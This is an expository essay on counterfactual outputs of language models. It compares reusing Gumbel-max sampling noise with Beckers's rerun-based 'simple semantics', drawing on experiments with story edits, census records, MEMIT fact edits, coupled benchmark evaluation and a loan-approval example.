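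Samplers that use a single random number can violate stability when there are more than two tokens. They usually divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in a fixed order, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the order is blue, green, red, and the probabilities change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. If the random number N is 0.45, the sampler picks "green" before the change and "blue" after it, even though the probability of "green" grew by a larger factor. The result also depends on the arbitrary order of the tokens.

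With only two possible outputs, stability determines the counterfactual probabilities. "Blue" must stay "blue", so if q is the probability that "red" becomes "blue", then 0.6 + 0.4q = 0.7 and q = 0.25.

With three or more outputs, different samplers can satisfy stability and still disagree. In an example that Beckers takes from other researchers, outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 after one prompt and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 after another. The model wrote B after the first prompt, but B is impossible after the second. Rerunning the model on the second prompt gives C with probability 0.6, while Gumbel-max gives C with probability about 0.65, and both results satisfy stability. Gumbel-max gives a higher probability because, given that the model chose B over A and C, the noise values for A and C are probably closer together. This makes C more likely, since its probability rose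 more than A's.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed strength, and a person adds independent random noise to each strength and chooses the option with the highest total. If a language model's sampler works this way, with the model's usual raw scores as the strengths and more than two tokens to choose from, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution. But this is a weak reason to believe that a given sampler works this way, because somebody could read the sampler's few lines of code, whereas we can't inspect the mechanism behind a person's choices.

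Stability also depends on what counts as the same output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing the noise always makes the observed token more probable. This can give odd results when a token's meaning depends on the prompt. Suppose a model must choose between A, surgery, and B, medication, and picks surgery with probability 0.6 however we label the options. It picks A. If we swap the labels and reuse the noise, it picks A again with probability 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, which changes its advice from surgery to medication.

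### What happens to longer texts

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure on a magical island, only for it to fade away. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the original until the captain sighted the island. She then wished for her lost love, who returned, and the story ended happily instead of sadly. The new name had changed the model's probabilities just enough to alter one token, and every later token depended on it.

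They also measured the similarity for replies to 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations. In each reply, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, each time regenerating everything after the replaced token. Across the resulting 4,000 texts, reusing the noise kept continuations closer to the original than fresh noise did in both models. For Llama, they also tried a sampler that uses a single random number. Reusing its noise also kept continuations closer to the original, but the effect was smaller than with Gumbel-max.

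Similarity depends partly on alignment, because the method attaches noise to positions in the text. If the new version needs one extra word near the beginning, every later word shifts one position and gets the noise originally used for the next word. The two texts can then diverge even if the model's probabilities for each idea have hardly changed.

In another experiment, the same two models generated census records in which each person's sex came before their occupation and income. Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex and regenerated what followed. In Llama's original records, men and women had the same median income. Yet when the sex was changed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

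The claim about "most men" depends on how the sampler uses its noise, because it is about pairs of outcomes for the same person. Gumbel-max will leave more incomes unchanged than fresh noise would. The average change in income doesn't depend on how the noise is used, so rerunning the model with fresh noise would estimate it too.

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and edited GPT2-XL's weights with MEMIT, a method for altering particular facts. They made one version that placed the Louvre in Rome and another that placed koalas in New Zealand. They then asked how 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences would have read if the edited model had written them. Reusing the sampling noise helps because two fresh samples can differ even when they come from the same model. With the same noise, an edit without side effects would leave unrelated continuations unchanged.

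The MEMIT edits changed about 10 to 15 per cent of the text, measured by edit distance, including later words that changed because earlier ones did. They were the most precise of the interventions tested, which also included steering a model's activations and training it to follow instructions.

For 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual versions put the museum in Rome and 45.4 per cent left it in Paris. Other details also changed. One sentence had the Louvre established in Paris in 1308 by a Bernard le Gendre, and its counterfactual had it established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

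The 54.6 per cent probably understates how often the edited model produces "Rome". Ravfogel and colleagues kept only sentences in which the original model had produced "Paris", so the inferred noise favours "Paris". Fresh runs of the edited model would show how well the edit worked in general, but not how those 75 sentences would have read under the edit.

### Comparing models with the same noise

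Shared noise can also reduce the number of samples an experiment needs. Suppose model A answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. We score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and estimate the difference between the models' average scores.

With separate noise, the variance of the difference in one pair of runs is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45. If both models use the same Gumbel noise, A is right whenever B is. The difference is then 1 in a tenth of the pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. We would need a fifth as many runs for the same precision. The same calculation applies to one model with two prompts.

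Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, report that shared noise can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks. Sharing noise affects only the precision of the estimate, not the average difference between models, so this use doesn't assume that the noise reveals what would have happened on a particular occasion.

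They also found that shared noise can change the rankings when models compete in pairs. In the example above, separate noise makes A the sole winner in 28 per cent of pairs and B in 18 per cent, so A wins 61 per cent of the decided contests. With shared noise, A is the sole winner in 10 per cent and B never is, so A wins all of them. Benz and colleagues suggest that rankings with shared noise may be more intuitive. But both win rates leave out ties, so they depend on how we pair the runs as well as on the models.

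### Is the noise part of the model?

Beckers argues that reusing noise is the wrong way to define a counterfactual output. In his view, the way a sampler produces its draws is an implementation detail. If we treat the draws as truly random, one run tells us what followed x on that occasion and nothing about what would have followed any other prompt. Once the prompt differs, the model draws every token under conditions that the original run never tested. The counterfactual distribution is then simply

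P(y* | x*), whatever y was.

He calls this the simple semantics. Under it, we can generate counterfactual outputs for any model by rerunning it, including commercial models whose samplers we can't inspect.

Beckers supports this with an example in which the software takes its seed from the time of day and somebody ran x on Tuesday. If we insist on the real noise, the answer to "What would the model have written after x*?" can be completely different from the answer to "What would it have written after x* if it had been Wednesday?" He thinks an account of the model shouldn't depend on such irrelevant details. He adds that Gumbel-max doesn't describe the real noise either, because it replaces the original sampler with one chosen for its stability.

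I think the best reply is that some runs do have recorded noise. If a company uses a Gumbel-max sampler and saves the random-number generator's states, it can replay Tuesday's run with x* and see what the program would have produced. The result may depend on the time of day, but many ordinary counterfactuals also depend on such details. Whether a driver would have avoided a crash by taking another road can depend on the minute she set out, and we answer by holding that minute fixed.

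Under the simple semantics, a small change to the prompt can also make an output's probability jump abruptly. Suppose a model asked for a number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely to give any of them, and it answers 417. For the same prompt on the same occasion, Beckers's account gives 417 a probability of 1. If we add "please", and the model is still equally likely to give any number, that probability falls to 0.001. With reused Gumbel noise, it stays at 1. The jump makes sense if the draw is truly random, since nothing then connects the two cases. It is harder to accept when the noise is saved in a file, because anyone can then use it to check what the model would have answered.

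Beckers accepts that people sometimes want counterfactuals close to the original output and offers a way to get them without modelling the noise. The method takes the model's distribution after x*, removes the outputs that stability rules out, and rescales the rest. In the colour example, however, this makes "blue" too likely. If the model originally answered "blue", the method gives "blue" with certainty. If it answered "red", stability rules out nothing, so the method gives "blue" with probability 0.7. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, although the model answers "blue" to x* only 70 per cent of the time. Gumbel-max gives the correct average because it describes a sampler that could exist.

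I would still use Beckers's account by default, because most people who ask why a model wrote something want to know about the model, and they rarely have a record of the noise. His objection is weaker when someone has recorded the noise and is asking about a particular run of a particular program.

### Which questions need the noise

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does changing the name alter the chance of approval? | Run both prompts many times |
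| What small change to the prompt would have led to a very different reply? | Run the edited prompts with fresh noise |
| How would this story read with another name and as little else changed as possible? | Reuse Gumbel noise |
| Which of two models is more accurate, if runs are expensive? | Share noise between them |
| What would this program have written on this occasion? | Replay the recorded noise with the original sampler |

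For the second question, Beckers points out that stability is a disadvantage. It favours outputs close to the original, which makes it harder to find a change in the prompt that would have made a real difference.

Anna's question is the last one in the table. The bank probably can't replay her run, but it can give her a range for the probability that she would have been approved under Andrew's name. Suppose the model recommends approval with probability 0.1 for Anna and 0.6 for Andrew. Out of 100 runs, it refuses Anna in 90 and would refuse Andrew in 40. At most 10 of Andrew's 40 refusals can fall in the 10 runs that approve Anna, so between 30 and 40 of them fall in the 90 runs that refuse her. The model would therefore approve Andrew in 50 to 60 of those 90 runs, which gives a probability between 0.56 and 0.67. Gumbel-max gives the lower figure, and rerunning the model with Andrew's name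 gives 0.6.

With two possible outputs, the width of this range is the smallest of the four probabilities divided by the probability of the observed output. The width is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, for Anna and 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, for the colours after an answer of "blue". The choice of method therefore matters little when one output is nearly certain after either prompt. The bank can tell Anna that she would more likely than not have been approved under the name Andrew, even if it knows only that the sampler's noise was unrelated to the name.
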